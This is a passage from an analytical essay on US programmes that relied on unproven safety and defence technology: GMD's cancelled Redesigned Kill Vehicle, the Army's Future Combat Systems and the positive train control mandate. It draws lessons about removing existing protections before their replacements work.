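A more serious omission is that none of the gates, as Guetlein described them, tests the interceptors against an enemy who adapts. Stein and colleagues argue that Russia and China could easily develop highly effective countermeasures. One of the simplest is a missile that burns faster. In the worked example above, shortening the boost phase from five minutes to three more than quadruples the number of interceptors needed. SDIO at least ran an exercise in 1989 in which one team devised countermeasures and another tried to defeat them, and the Reagan administration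 had Nitze's test. The "affordable and scalable" rule could serve the same purpose if the Pentagon compared the price of adding interceptors with the price of adding missiles. Guetlein mentions no such comparison, and no maximum price, in his public explanations of the rule.

The gates do not provide a fallback either. Guetlein has spoken of "other options" and "pathways to pivot away" from any late component, but has not named a replacement for boost-phase interception. Aviation Week mentions that Golden Dome might need to develop powerful lasers and other directed-energy weapons anyway. SDIO spent $4.9 billion on directed energy between 1985 and 1993 without reaching a full system demonstration, and in the 1980s it had turned to interceptors partly because lasers were too immature. The Patriot, THAAD and Aegis systems that Golden Dome will connect already exist, but they engage missiles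 or warheads later in flight. If the Pentagon drops the orbital layer and finds nothing to replace it, the defence will have to begin after an ICBM has released its warheads and decoys.

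## The Redesigned Kill Vehicle: a component cancelled while the system stayed in service

After Brilliant Pebbles ended, the United States continued to develop ground-based interceptors, and the first entered service in 2004. The system, Ground-based Midcourse Defense (GMD), now has 44 interceptors in silos in Alaska and California. It is meant to stop a small long-range missile attack from North Korea or Iran. In 2014 the Missile Defense Agency (MDA), which develops GMD for the Pentagon, announced a replacement for the kill vehicle, the component that hits the warhead. The Pentagon cancelled the replacement in 2019, and GMD has stayed in service with the old kill vehicle.

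### What a kill vehicle does

A GMD interceptor attacks later in a missile's flight than Brilliant Pebbles would have, while the warhead is coasting through space. Radars and satellites track the warhead, and a rocket carries a kill vehicle towards the point where it should meet the warhead. The kill vehicle separates from the rocket, uses a sensor called a seeker to tell the warhead from any decoys, and steers into the warhead.

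CSIS's *A New Generation of Homeland Missile Defense Interceptors* describes the existing kill vehicles as "essentially advanced prototypes" that used 1990s technology and whose complex designs made them unreliable and hard to produce. GAO's *Missile Defense* (2020) found that MDA had produced each of three successive versions for operational use before showing that it could hit a target. MDA spent $186 million correcting a design flaw in interceptors it had already fielded.

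From 2007 to 2019, GMD succeeded in five of eight intercept tests. Reif (2019) points out in *National Missile Defense Set Back* that the oldest version of the kill vehicle, which sat on 20 of the 44 interceptors, missed its target in 2013 and had not intercepted one since 2008.

Commanders would compensate by firing several interceptors at each missile. If each has a five in eight chance of hitting, and the misses are independent, the chance that four all miss is (3/8)⁴, or 2%. If a new kill vehicle hit nine times in ten, two interceptors would both miss only 1% of the time. The 44 interceptors could then engage 22 missiles instead of 11, so a more reliable kill vehicle could be worth as much as doubling the fleet. Assuming independence could understate the existing system's chance of failure, because a shared design flaw could make all four interceptors miss together. Eight tests are also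 too few to establish the hit rate, since five hits are consistent with a true rate anywhere from about 25% to 90%.

### Parts from another missile

MDA wanted the Redesigned Kill Vehicle (RKV) to perform better than the old ones and to be easier to build, test and maintain. It planned to field the first by 2020. The RKV would go on 20 additional interceptors in Alaska, bringing the total to 64, and would then replace the older kill vehicles. The first approved plan, in 2015, put development and eight production units at $870 million over six and a half years. Boeing held the contract, and Raytheon developed the RKV as its subcontractor. MDA merged several companies' concepts into one design instead of holding a full competition.

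To save money and avoid immature technology, MDA chose commercial off-the-shelf parts and components from the Standard Missile-3 (SM-3) Block IIA. The United States was developing this smaller interceptor with Japan to counter shorter-range missiles. The components seemed mature, but the RKV was a new use for them, and a programme should reassess a technology's maturity when it is put to a new use. The SM-3 Block IIA was also unfinished. It failed a flight test in January 2018, and the Pentagon did not approve its initial production until October 2019, two months after cancelling the RKV. One reason for that delay was a study of whether the faults that ended the RKV also affected the SM-3 Block IIA.

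The details of those faults are classified. GAO attributes the cancellation mainly to the commercial and reused parts, while public reports cited by CSIS point to the seeker. The two accounts may describe the same problem, but outsiders can't check whether it could have been fixed.

### The warnings

GAO traced the RKV's problems to 2010, before the programme existed. The table combines that account with two earlier GAO warnings that Reif describes.

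| Date | Who gave the warning | What it concerned | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2010 | Johns Hopkins University Applied Physics Laboratory | Specific performance risks in the SM-3 Block IIA | MDA's engineers tried to enforce the relevant requirements, but the agency waived them in June 2015 |
| November 2015 | The RKV programme's own requirements review | The same risks, now rated highly likely and with major consequences | The programme left design changes for later, with waivers as a further option |
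| March 2017 | A member of a red team, a panel that looks for weaknesses in a plan | Too little time in the schedule if the planned remedies failed | The design review concluded that the remedies would remove almost all the risk |
| May 2017 | GAO, reporting the doubts of two military commands | Whether the seeker could detect and track ICBM-range threats | The Pentagon did not carry out the comprehensive review that GAO recommended |
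| May 2018 | GAO | A plan to start production on the basis of design reviews, without flight tests | The programme continued towards its critical design review |

MDA and its contractors justified the 2015 waiver by saying that a redesign after the SM-3's critical design review would cost too much and take too long. Having passed that gate had become a reason not to correct the design. The possibility of a waiver also weakened the RKV's own gates, because the programme could expect to pass them without meeting the requirement.

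Management priorities mattered too. Contractors told GAO that MDA's leaders had emphasised using the same parts in both missiles until the leadership changed in 2017, and that the agency then put more weight on meeting the requirements.

Another reason was that MDA ran a critical series of parts tests only after the preliminary design review of March 2017. Until the results came in, managers had only conflicting judgements to weigh, and those who wanted to continue could reasonably say that nothing had failed. That is the most charitable explanation, but MDA had chosen the order of the tests, and its own review had rated the risks as severe in 2015.

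Late in 2017, MDA decided to speed up the RKV by starting production at the critical design review and beginning to field it after a single intercept test, a clear case of concurrency. Congress added money in 2018 to accelerate the work. GAO warned that the new plan was more likely to prolong the effort, and the estimated time to complete development and initial production had already risen from 6.5 years to 8.75, and the estimated cost from $870 million to $2.3 billion. The plan included 20 production units instead of eight, but GAO calculated that the larger order explained less than 15% of the programme's total growth in cost and time.

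### The decision to stop

In October 2018 the programme briefed senior leaders on whether it was ready for the critical design review. Preliminary results from the parts tests showed significant performance risk. MDA and Boeing formally postponed the review in December because, in the Pentagon's words, "certain critical components" had failed to meet the contract's technical requirements. They moved it to fiscal year 2021 and kept testing the suspect parts. In March 2019 MDA announced a two-year delay.

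On 24 May 2019 MDA ordered Boeing to stop work while the agency studied alternatives. According to Defense News, the order came from Michael Griffin, the under secretary of defense for research and engineering, who had been on the 2017 red team and given the warning about the schedule. On 14 August Griffin decided to terminate the contract, effective 22 August. The Pentagon said the design problems were either insurmountable or too expensive to correct.

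By then MDA had spent $1.21 billion, $340 million more than its first estimate for all development and the first eight kill vehicles. Since 2015, the estimated total had risen by more than 230%, to $2.91 billion, and the schedule had grown by more than four years, to 10.75 years. About 70% of the cost increase came with the 2017 acceleration plan, before the parts tests had revealed the problem. MDA blamed the financial trouble mainly on redesign, buying materials in advance, trying to recover the schedule and adding many staff. Boeing was left with thousands of pieces of RKV hardware, some of which it might be able to use on the SM-3.

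In a Pentagon statement quoted by Defense News, Griffin called the termination "the responsible thing to do". He added that development programmes sometimes run into problems and that the department had stopped after due diligence. According to CSIS, he also argued that the money had bought knowledge for the next programme. Rear Admiral Jon Hill, MDA's deputy director, had said in March that it would have been wrong to repeat the 2004 decision to deploy a system with reliability problems.

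This defence has some force. The agency had fielded three earlier versions before proving them, and this time it stopped an unproven design at a gate before production. Continuing would have cost about another $1.7 billion by the latest estimate, for a kill vehicle that might never have met its requirement. But the process caught the problem late. Parts tests in 2016 could have exposed it before MDA ordered materials and hired staff for an accelerated programme. The two parties' leaders on the House subcommittee responsible for missile defence also asked the Pentagon to justify the termination and show how it had compared the alternatives.

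### A need that remained

Brilliant Pebbles ended after the Soviet attack it was first meant to stop had become much less likely. The RKV was still needed when Griffin cancelled it. The Pentagon still wanted a more reliable kill vehicle and 20 more interceptors, and North Korea was still improving its missiles. Griffin's decision concerned only the component. The Pentagon did not conclude that the old kill vehicles were good enough or that the threat had receded, so it had to rely on the old ones while it tried again to develop a replacement.

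MDA had not prepared them for that role. The interceptors had an initial service life of 20 years, which the oldest, dating from between 2004 and 2007, would reach between 2024 and 2027. The agency had decided against upgrading the oldest kill vehicles because it expected to start replacing them with RKVs in 2020, and that decision weakened the fallback.

The cancellation also made the old fleet harder to test. MDA had few spare interceptors, and GMD had averaged less than one flight test a year, although early plans had projected up to four. By 2020 the agency had not tested an interception at night or against several incoming missiles at once. Officials responsible for operational testing told GAO they were worried about the ageing fleet and the lack of tests against realistic threats.

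The old kill vehicles had improved in the meantime, however. After engineering changes, GMD succeeded in three consecutive intercept tests. These included its first against an ICBM-class target, in May 2017, and its first with two interceptors fired at one target, in March 2019. The country was probably better protected when the RKV program ended than when MDA announced the program, although by less than planned.

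Extending the life of the interceptors became the main way to preserve that protection. Senate appropriators added about $532 million for this in September 2019, and the work continues. A summary of budget documents by HigherGov, a government contracting database, describes a programme to repair the interceptors, study how they age and keep them in service until the agency retires or replaces them.

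The 20 additional interceptors did not arrive. *Pentagon Seeks New Missile Interceptor* (Reif, 2019) reported that MDA was still building silos for them, and Boeing finished the last silo in 2025. CSIS suggested an interim kill vehicle that would correct the RKV's faults and replace the oldest units before 2030. In 2020 the Senate Armed Services Committee wanted 20 interim interceptors in place by 2026. But Defense News (2025) still counted 44 interceptors in service that August, the same number as when the RKV was cancelled.

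### The Next Generation Interceptor

The Pentagon chose to replace the whole interceptor. The Next Generation Interceptor (NGI) has a new rocket and a new kill vehicle, and early reports suggested that each rocket would carry several kill vehicles. One interceptor could then attack several objects if sensors could not tell the warhead from its decoys. This design also made the programme more ambitious than the one that had just failed. As CSIS noted, engineers would need a reliable kill vehicle that they could shrink, and the RKV programme had not produced one. The case for accepting that risk was that a simpler replacement might be inadequate against the decoys of the 2030s.

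MDA changed its methods. It planned to keep two companies competing at least until the preliminary design review, test critical parts before that review, and achieve two successful intercepts before starting production. It had first proposed to start production after one flight without an intercept, but added the two intercepts after consulting the Pentagon's testing office.

Some of this discipline has since weakened. In April 2024 MDA ended the competition about a year early and chose Lockheed Martin. Its director, Lieutenant General Heath Collins, attributed the decision to funding. Two months later GAO reported that the programme planned to overlap design with production to speed up flight testing. GAO also called the schedule optimistic compared with those of similar weapons.

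In spring 2025 Collins disclosed a delay of at least 18 months, mainly because of the new solid-fuel rocket motor. The previous plan was to have an initial capability by September 2028. Collins said the motor would have been the greatest risk with either company, whereas Defense Daily's *MDA Director Says NGI On Track To Close Design Phase This Year* attributes delays to the early choice of contractor. Lockheed has since brought in Northrop Grumman, its former competitor, as a backup motor supplier, according to Defense Daily's *Lockheed Using Northrop Grumman As NGI Rocket Motor Backup*. This restores a little of the protection the programme gave up when it chose a single contractor in 2024.

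In August 2026, Lockheed announced a successful ground firing of the Next Generation Interceptor's second-stage motor. It expected to pass the critical design review by the end of the year and to field the interceptor by 2030, according to Defense One's *ICBM killer passes two key tests ahead of design review, Lockheed says* (2026). GAO did not assess the $18 billion programme in its 2026 weapons survey because the programme had no long-term cost and schedule baselines to measure progress against.

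The 2030 date allows little time for further problems. At GMD's past rate of less than one flight test a year, two intercepts would take more than two years even if both succeeded at the first attempt. Across all its programmes, MDA carried out only 37% of its planned flight tests on schedule between 2010 and 2019. Griffin, who left the Pentagon in July 2020, had said he did not expect NGI to be in service in less than ten years. The agency was then still aiming for about 2028.

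If NGI arrives in 2030, it will come ten years after the first date set for the RKV, and the oldest interceptors still in their silos will be at least 23 years old. Lieutenant General Sean Gainey, the Army's senior missile defence commander, called the latest delay "obviously concerning" (Sherman, 2025, *Army top missile defense general unsettled by NGI delay*). In April 2026 Marc Berkowitz, the assistant secretary of defense for space policy, told senators that the country still had only a "very limited" single-layer defence, which was losing effectiveness against more advanced threats (Senate Armed Services Committee, 2026, *To Receive Testimony on the Department of Defense Missile Defense Activities*). Berkowitz was arguing for Golden Dome and so had a reason to emphasise the existing system's weakness, but the age of the interceptors and the empty silos support his point.

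## Future Combat Systems: armour given up for protection that was not ready

Future Combat Systems (FCS) was a US Army programme to equip 15 brigades, about a third of the active force, with new armoured vehicles, drones, ground robots and sensors linked by a wireless network. Boeing began development in May 2003, and in April 2009 Defense Secretary Robert Gates announced that the Pentagon would cancel the vehicles. RAND's *Lessons from the Army's Future Combat Systems Program* (2012), an Army-commissioned history, describes FCS as the largest and most ambitious acquisition the service had ever planned.

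When the Pentagon cancelled the RKV, the old kill vehicles were still in their silos. The Army took a different risk with FCS by planning vehicles without most of the armour that protects a tank crew and counting on unfinished technology to keep their crews alive.

### Why the Army wanted lighter vehicles

The planners were responding to the Army's difficulty in getting armoured forces to a war quickly. During the Kosovo war of 1999, critics faulted the Army for taking so long to deploy to neighbouring Albania. Its heavy units relied on the Abrams tank, which weighs more than 60 US tons (about 54 tonnes), and typically needed about a month to reach a war. Airborne troops could arrive within days but had few armoured vehicles.

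There was also a military argument for speed. In the Army's wargames, an invader became much harder to dislodge after having time to dig in, especially in cities. A modest force arriving in the first week might therefore achieve more than a large one arriving in the fifth, and might even deter the invasion. In October 1999 General Eric Shinseki, the Army's chief of staff, set a goal of putting a brigade anywhere in the world within 96 hours and five divisions within 30 days.

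Several former officials told RAND that nobody had validated the 96-hour goal, and a RAND study in 2001 found that the Air Force's large transports could not meet the Army's goals on their own, partly because many countries have few runways that can take them. The planners therefore turned to the C-130, a smaller propeller aircraft that can land on unpaved strips and lift about 20 tons. In early 2000 the government told competing contractors that they could trade away any requirement except that the vehicles fit in a C-130 and weigh less than 20 tons when ready to fight. The Army later lowered the weight limit to 19 tons.

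### From aircraft to armour to network

The rest of the design followed from that weight limit:

1. A vehicle that weighs less than a third as much as a tank cannot carry a tank's armour.
2. Its crew must therefore avoid most attacks, by using sensors and a network to find the enemy first and strike from a distance.
3. If an enemy still manages to fire, an active protection system has to destroy the incoming round before it hits.
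4. The light armour has to stop whatever gets through.

An active protection system defends a single vehicle against rockets and missiles. Its sensors detect one in flight, a computer works out whether and where it will hit, and a launcher fires a small warhead to destroy it or knock it off course. A rocket-propelled grenade fired from 100 metres away arrives in about half a second, so the system has to act without waiting for the crew. The FCS version had to cover every direction.

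A worked example with invented numbers shows how much depended on the new layers. Suppose an enemy has 100 chances to attack. The network lets the crew escape or prevent 80% of the attacks, and active protection stops 80% of the rounds fired. Light armour stops half of the rounds that hit, while a tank's armour would stop 90%.

| Vehicle and working layers | Rounds fired at it | Rounds that hit | Rounds that penetrate |
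|---|---|---|---|
| Light, with network and active protection | 20 | 4 | 2 |
| Light, with network only | 20 | 20 | 10 |
| Light, with active protection only | 100 | 20 | 10 |
| Light, with neither | 100 | 100 | 50 |
| Heavy, with neither | 100 | 100 | 10 |
| Heavy, with active protection only | 100 | 20 | 2 |

If both new layers of protection work, the light vehicle is five times as safe as the old heavy one. If one layer is late, the two vehicles are equally safe, and if both are late, the light vehicle is five times as dangerous. If the layers have equal and independent chances of being ready, that chance must exceed about 69% for the light vehicle to be safer on average than the old one.

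The Army's planners allowed for uncertainty in their documents and did not, as some critics supposed, assume perfect intelligence. But they also required a commander's display to show "no appreciable difference" from events on the ground, a standard that a network working only fairly well was unlikely to meet.

The vehicles' weight limit depended on an aircraft that was also unfinished. Planners had chosen the C-130 as a stand-in for a future aircraft that would take off vertically and carry armoured vehicles deep into enemy territory. In October 2002 the Army dropped long-term funding for the future aircraft but kept the weight limit.

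### Three mature technologies out of 44

GAO published a series of counts of the programme's critical technologies, based on the Army's own ratings. A technology is mature at level 7 under the audit standard.

| Date | Level 7 or higher | Level 6 | Level 5 or lower |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start of development, 2003 | 0 | 10 | 42 |
| August 2006 | 1 | 34 | 11 |
| July 2007 | 2 | 30 | 12 |
| January 2009 | 3 | 37 | 4 |
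| Army forecast for critical design review, 2011 | 6 | 38 | 0 |
| Army forecast for production decision, 2013 | 44 | 0 | 0 |

The total number of technologies fell from 52 to 44 because the Army removed some from the list, so the counts may overstate the progress. Independent reviewers had not yet confirmed 13 of the level 6 ratings from January 2009. Three technologies had reached level 7 in nearly six years, and the Army expected 38 more to reach it in the two years before production. Army engineers argued that progress beyond level 6 was a matter of integrating technologies rather than developing them. Even on that view, the programme still had to do most of the integration, and the system had more parts to connect than any the Army had built.

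Every layer of crew protection depended on unfinished work. After a demonstration in late 2008, the Army declared that short-range active protection had reached level 6, but it had postponed a demonstration that the system could stop anti-tank missiles to 2011 or 2012. It was developing the light armour in four stages. The first was for prototypes only, and engineers expected the second to be too heavy. The third, meant for the first production vehicles, was due to reach level 6 in 2012.

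The network was further behind. Testers had connected 30 nodes, but a brigade might need 5,000, and networks of this type slow down as they grow. The software estimate had more than tripled since 2003, to over 100 million lines of code. Army officials told GAO that even with extra money and complete success, the radios and other communications equipment would not fully meet FCS requirements until 2017 or 2018. The first brigade was due in 2015, so its crews would have spent two or three years in vehicles designed around a network that was still incomplete.

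Separate Army and joint programmes were developing the radios and had written their requirements without detailed reference to FCS. Engineers considered 50–85°C a normal temperature inside the new vehicles, but the specification for the main vehicle radio did not extend to that range. RAND found that, for several years, the managers of two communications programmes barred their engineers from talking to colleagues on FCS because they worried that news of technical problems would get out.

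These delays raised the cost. The Army's estimate for the whole programme rose from $92 billion at the start to $108 billion by March 2005, when GAO testified, and $159 billion by 2009. In 2007 the Army cut the number of systems from 18 to 14, but the estimate barely changed.

### Protecting the weight limit

Transport specialists had warned that 19 tons was too close to the C-130's maximum. One common model could make an assault landing with no more than 17 tons on a combat mission, with armour fitted to the aircraft and fuel in reserve. Army combat vehicles also tend to gain weight in service, and in August 2002 the specialists advised planning for growth of 25%. If a 19-ton vehicle gained half that much, the aircraft could carry it only 30 nautical miles in ideal conditions. Boeing's own study recommended a limit of 13.7 or 15.2 tons, depending on how far away the nearest fuel was.

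By June 2003, a month after development began, the designs for all eight types of manned vehicle exceeded the weight limit. The lightest weighed 21.5 tons when stripped for flight, and the heaviest 29.2 tons when ready for combat. The Army raised the limit on combat weight to 24 tons, then to 27.4 in January 2008 and later to 30. Engineers called the problem a "death spiral" because extra armour required a stronger engine and suspension, which added more weight.

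The Army kept the official limit of 19 tons for a vehicle in flight but reduced what the vehicle had to carry. It cut the fuel from three-quarters of a tank to a quarter, moved the passengers to other aircraft, and reduced the ammunition to enough for limited self-defence. Protection against heavy machine guns became a kit that the crew would attach after landing. The Army also raised the time allowed for making a vehicle fully ready from 30 minutes to between four and six hours, although the original purpose had been to fight on arrival.

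RAND points out that the Stryker, a wheeled vehicle the Army was already using, had built-in armour against heavy machine guns. The Army had accepted a vehicle that would have less protection than the Stryker during its first hours on the ground, to preserve a number that was supposed to make the force more useful.

Some leaders later said that they had never taken the number literally. Lieutenant General Joseph Yakovac, who managed the programme from 2001 to 2003, said in 2009 that the C-130 was a design constraint to keep the weight down. Such a constraint had some merit, since a demanding target can force engineers to save weight, and smaller vehicles would also be easier to supply and could cross more bridges. But if few people expected the vehicles to fly into battle by C-130, the case for the trade was weaker, because the designers were giving up armour for an ability the Army would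 probably never have.

The process for getting relief from a requirement typically took six to 18 months. At one point the programme had approved 17 of the 147 changes the vehicle teams had proposed. Engineers recalled Army representatives telling them to work harder on the problem.

### What roadside bombs did to the argument

The planners had designed FCS mainly for war against another state's army. They assumed that a force able to defeat tanks could also handle weaker opponents. The insurgency in Iraq, which began soon after the programme did, contradicted that assumption.

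A buried bomb gets past both new layers, because active protection has no incoming round to shoot down and the network has to find a hidden object or pick out the person who planted it from everyone else in the street. This corresponds to the case in the worked example where the light vehicle has neither layer, and the crew's survival depends on the hull and armour.

The Defense Intelligence Agency made a similar objection when it reviewed the requirements in 2005. Its reviewer wrote that relying on information to gain a decisive advantage created an "insatiable and unrealistic requirement" for real-time intelligence about who people were and what they intended. The Army office responsible for the requirements replied that they did not assume FCS could detect every threat. The reply was accurate, but it did not explain what would protect the crew from threats that FCS missed.

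Combat experience also showed that a 24-ton vehicle would not survive large mine blasts, according to Government Executive's *GAO* (2008), so the Army raised its target weight to 28 tons. Auditors doubted that the vehicles would stay within even that limit. Above 30 tons, three of them would no longer fit in a C-17 transport aircraft, and the Army would lose much of the mobility for which it had given up the armour.

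Meanwhile the Pentagon spent $25 billion on MRAPs, heavily armoured trucks designed to survive mines and ambushes. RAND concluded that no tactical intelligence then achievable could substitute for physical protection. That conclusion applies to the technology of the time and mainly to one kind of war. The wars in Iraq and Afghanistan did not test whether intelligence could replace armour against an enemy with tanks, and the Army cancelled the Future Combat Systems vehicles before anyone could test it.

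### The cancellation and what survived

Congress had ordered a formal review for 2009 to decide whether FCS should continue. The review required evidence on technology, demonstrations and cost, but it was scheduled for six years into development, when the programme would have spent about 60% of its development money. Gates announced his decision on 6 April, before the review took place, and the Pentagon formally cancelled the programme in June.

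Gates gave four reasons. There were significant unanswered questions about the vehicles' design. The vehicles relied on information and low weight in place of armour, which did not adequately reflect the lessons of Iraq and Afghanistan. The Army's plan had no role for the MRAPs it had just bought. He also objected to the contract, particularly its fees. Only the questions about the design could refer directly to immature technology. The objection about armour would have applied even if the network had been on time.

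RAND puts spending at about $14 billion by the cancellation. The Army planned to give seven infantry brigades some of the smaller products, including a missile launcher, ground sensors, a small drone, a small robot and a kit to connect vehicles to the network. By 2012 only a few of these were still in development. The Army also started a new infantry vehicle, the Ground Combat Vehicle, and cancelled it in 2014. FCS was meant to replace the Bradley infantry vehicle. The Army's latest attempt to replace it is the XM30, whose immature technologies GAO has since criticised.

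The Stryker did better. Shinseki had wanted it as a stopgap until FCS was ready, and the Army based it on an existing Canadian vehicle. The contract was in place by November 2000, and the first Stryker brigade went to Iraq three years later. The Stryker could not meet the 96-hour goal, but it gave the Army a force between its heavy and light units, using technology that already worked.

The Army also still had its older vehicles, though it had not treated them as a fallback. Its budget plan for 2002 left $14 billion of upgrades to existing forces unfunded, partly to pay for research on the future force. GAO reported that as late as 2009 the Army was proposing to defer upgrades to the Abrams and the Bradley to free money for FCS. Gates stopped the new vehicles before any brigade received them, so no crew went to war in one and the Army could go back to the older ones. Going back would have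 been harder a few years later, with the first brigades converted and the upgrades still deferred.

### Active protection on heavy vehicles

The planners turned out to be right about active protection. The Israeli system Trophy made its first combat interception in March 2011, four years before the first FCS brigade was due, when it stopped an anti-tank rocket fired at a Merkava tank near Gaza. The US Army began buying Trophy for some of its Abrams tanks in 2018 and later ordered another Israeli system, Iron Fist, for Bradleys.

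The Abrams and the Merkava each weigh more than 60 tons, and both kept their armour when they received Trophy. If Trophy fails, runs out of ammunition or meets a weapon it cannot stop, the crew is about as safe as before. In the worked example, a failure of active protection on a heavy vehicle raises the number of penetrating rounds from 2 to 10, which is the number without the system. On a light vehicle without a working network, the same failure raises the number from 10 to 50.

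An immature measure is therefore most dangerous when planners remove an existing one to make room for it, because a delay then leaves people less protected than before. If planners had kept the existing measure, a delay would only postpone the expected improvement. The lost protection can be difficult to restore, as the FCS engineers found when they tried to put armour back on a vehicle whose engine and suspension they had designed for a lower weight.

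Keeping the armour alongside active protection, however, would not have helped the Army get to a war quickly, because a tank with active protection is no easier to transport by air than one without it. To gain that speed, planners would have had to remove armour at some point, but they could have waited until its replacement had been shown to work on vehicles that did not yet depend on it. A restructuring in 2004 took a step in this direction by adding "spin-outs", early deliveries of FCS equipment to existing units. But the Army continued designing the light vehicles at the same time, and scheduled the first large test of the network for 2012, after it would have settled their design.

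## Two US laws that required safety technology before it was ready

The Army was buying Future Combat Systems for its own use, so the defense secretary could cancel the vehicles. When Congress requires a safety technology, the companies and agencies that must deliver it cannot cancel it. A 2008 law gave railways until the end of 2015 to install automatic braking, and they finished five years late. A 2021 law directed a regulator to require that cars detect impaired drivers. The regulator missed its deadline of November 2024, and by late October 2026 it had not proposed a rule.

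### How positive train control works

Positive train control (PTC) brakes a train when its driver fails to. A computer on the locomotive receives speed limits, the state of signals and switches, and how far the train is authorized to go. It finds the train's position by GPS or from transponders in the track. If the train is approaching a red signal or a sharp curve too fast, the computer warns the driver, and if the driver doesn't respond, it applies the brakes. It has to act early because a large freight train can need several miles to stop.

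PTC guards against collisions between trains, derailments caused by speeding, trains entering a work zone, and trains running through a switch left in the wrong position. It does not protect trespassers or drivers at level crossings. Of the 7,695 people who died on American railways in the ten years to February 2016, 95% belonged to those two groups and only 75 people were passengers, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Positive Train Control (PTC)*.

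The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates transport accidents, had wanted automatic train control since two commuter trains collided in Darien, Connecticut, in 1969. But in 2004 the Federal Railroad Administration (FRA), which regulates rail safety, told Congress that positive train control (PTC) would cost more than its direct safety benefits were worth, though it expected the price to fall.

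On 12 September 2008, a commuter train driver in Chatsworth, Los Angeles, missed a red signal while texting and hit a freight train head-on. The crash killed 25 people. A bill requiring positive train control (PTC) was already before Congress, and it became law 34 days after the crash. The law applied to main lines that carried passengers or chemicals that are poisonous to inhale.

Congress had decided that passengers should have the protection even though the economic case had not improved. In 2009 FRA estimated that the equipment would cost more than $10 billion to install and $850 million a year to maintain. The maintenance alone would cost over nine times the estimated safety benefits of $90 million a year.

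### Why the railways were late

Engineers had demonstrated the principle of PTC before 2008. Burlington Northern, a freight railway, had helped develop a radio-based system in the 1980s that worked but cost too much to install nationwide, and Amtrak, the national passenger railway, had automatic control on part of its network. But PTC has more than 20 major components, many of which were first-generation products. GAO's *Positive Train Control* (2015) cites FRA's finding that nobody had designed or tested any of these components to work with so many others. The complete system would have scored poorly on the readiness scale, even though some of its parts would have scored well.

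The law also required interoperability, meaning that any train had to work with the PTC system of any track it used. American railways often run trains as "tenants" on a "host" company's line, and one large freight railway had to decide which of its 260 tenants needed the equipment. A company could equip its own track and locomotives and still have to wait for other companies to equip theirs.

The single national deadline also meant that all the railways needed the same specialists at once, and they were buying from the same few suppliers. Two companies made the central servers, two made the onboard computers and three made the trackside equipment. One small railway could not get suppliers to return its calls until a large railway intervened. A commuter railway said that some of its costs had tripled.

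PTC messages also need radio spectrum, and in April 2015 more than half of commuter railways had not obtained enough. The seven largest freight railways had formed a consortium to buy licences, but they put up about 10,000 radio poles without the required review of effects on the environment and on historic and tribal sites. In 2013 the Federal Communications Commission asked them to stop building, and railways told GAO that they lost at least a year. FRA officials had not foreseen this problem.

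Cost was mainly a problem for smaller operators. None of the four large freight companies GAO interviewed named it as an obstacle, but five of the 13 commuter railways did. Those five thought work such as repairing bridges should come first. One received bids four times as high as its estimate. A small freight railway expected to spend $32 million on the technology, as much as it normally invested in ten years.

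Some railways tried to save time by installing hardware before the software was final, and one then found thousands of defects. By September 2015, 20 of the 29 railways that GAO interviewed expected to finish one to five years late, and three had no completion date. Several said an extension would not change their plans, because the technical work would take just as long either way.

Congress had to choose between moving the deadline and risking a disruption of rail services. The Obama administration had called the date unworkable, and the chairman of the Surface Transportation Board, which regulates rail commerce, had warned of problems for rail customers, according to Railway Age's *GAO report confirms need for PTC deadline extension*. On 29 October 2015, two months before the deadline, Congress moved it to the end of 2018, and railways that met certain conditions could have until the end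 of 2020. Another law that December barred FRA from requiring railways to plan for the 2018 deadline, so 2020 became the working deadline for most of them.

### The crashes during the wait

NTSB investigated 22 accidents between the 2008 law and September 2018 that PTC could have prevented. They killed 29 people and injured more than 500, according to Sumwalt (2018), in *The State of Positive Train Control Implementation in the United States*, who was then the board's chairman. These are the fatal ones he described:

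| Date | Place | What happened | Deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2012 | Near Goodwell, Oklahoma | Two freight trains collided after a crew's inattention | 3 |
| December 2013 | The Bronx, New York | A tired driver took a curve far too fast | 4 |
| May 2015 | Philadelphia | An Amtrak train entered a 50 mph curve at 106 mph | 8 |
| December 2017 | DuPont, Washington | An Amtrak train entered a 30 mph curve at 78 mph | 3 |
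| February 2018 | Cayce, South Carolina | A misplaced switch sent an Amtrak train into a parked freight train | 2 |

The Philadelphia crash killed eight people seven months before the original deadline, within the seven years Congress had allowed for installation, so the extension did not cause it. The DuPont and Cayce crashes came after that deadline, and at least those five deaths can be attributed to the delay.

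The DuPont train was making its first regular passenger run over a new route, where PTC was not yet working, when it derailed from a bridge onto a motorway. Investigators also examined Amtrak's safety management, since a railway can make drivers slow down for a known curve without PTC.

In some places older technology could have filled the gap. Before the Philadelphia crash, Amtrak had left automatic train control off that stretch of track on the basis of a risk analysis. In the Bronx, Metro-North's system kept trains apart but did not enforce speed limits on curves, although other commuter railways had systems that did. After the Bronx crash, which killed four people, FRA ordered Metro-North to add speed control and to put a second crew member on trains at certain locations until it had done so. Metro-North could have adopted this workable fallback before the crash.

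At Cayce, the installation work had removed an existing protection. The freight company had switched off the signals, partly to prepare for PTC, and a dispatcher was directing trains by giving crews permission to use the line. A crew left a switch open, and nothing warned the approaching train. Two freight trains had collided in the same way at Granger, Wyoming, in 2016. Unlike the Army's plan to give up armour before its replacement worked, the loss of signals was meant to be temporary, but while it lasted, safety depended on crews making no mistakes.

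The NTSB urged the FRA to order trains to slow down in these conditions until a crew had checked the switch. The FRA drafted an advisory that railways did not have to follow, and the NTSB classified the response as unacceptable.

### Why the 2020 deadline held

Only four railways finished by the end of 2018. In June of that year, PTC was working on 66% of the freight route miles that needed it and 2% of the passenger network. GAO found in March 2018 that as many as two-thirds of commuter railways might not have allowed enough time for important steps, even with the extended deadline.

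This time, the law required railways to show physical progress to get a further delay. Reyes (2018), then FRA's chief counsel, explained the conditions to Congress in *Oversight of Positive Train Control Implementation in the United States*. By the end of 2018, a railway had to have installed all its hardware, acquired all its spectrum, trained the staff already working with PTC and, in most cases, begun testing it on trains in regular service. Amtrak and the largest freight companies had to be testing or using it on most of the track where the law required it.

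FRA also supervised the work more closely. In 2015 GAO found that the railways' annual reports were too vague to show which railways were falling behind. FRA then collected quarterly reports, fined railways for missing interim targets, and in February 2020 named eight that might not finish on time. It had no power to grant another extension, and its head promised to seek the maximum penalty for any railway that was late. Unlike AI companies, which can revise their voluntary commitments, the railways could not change the deadline themselves.

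The maximum fine in 2018 was about $28,000 per violation per day, which was small compared with the more than $14 billion the industry expected to spend on the system. Railways were probably more worried about losing service. Some told GAO that they would probably suspend some trains or replace them with buses if they missed the deadline (*Positive Train Control*, 2020).

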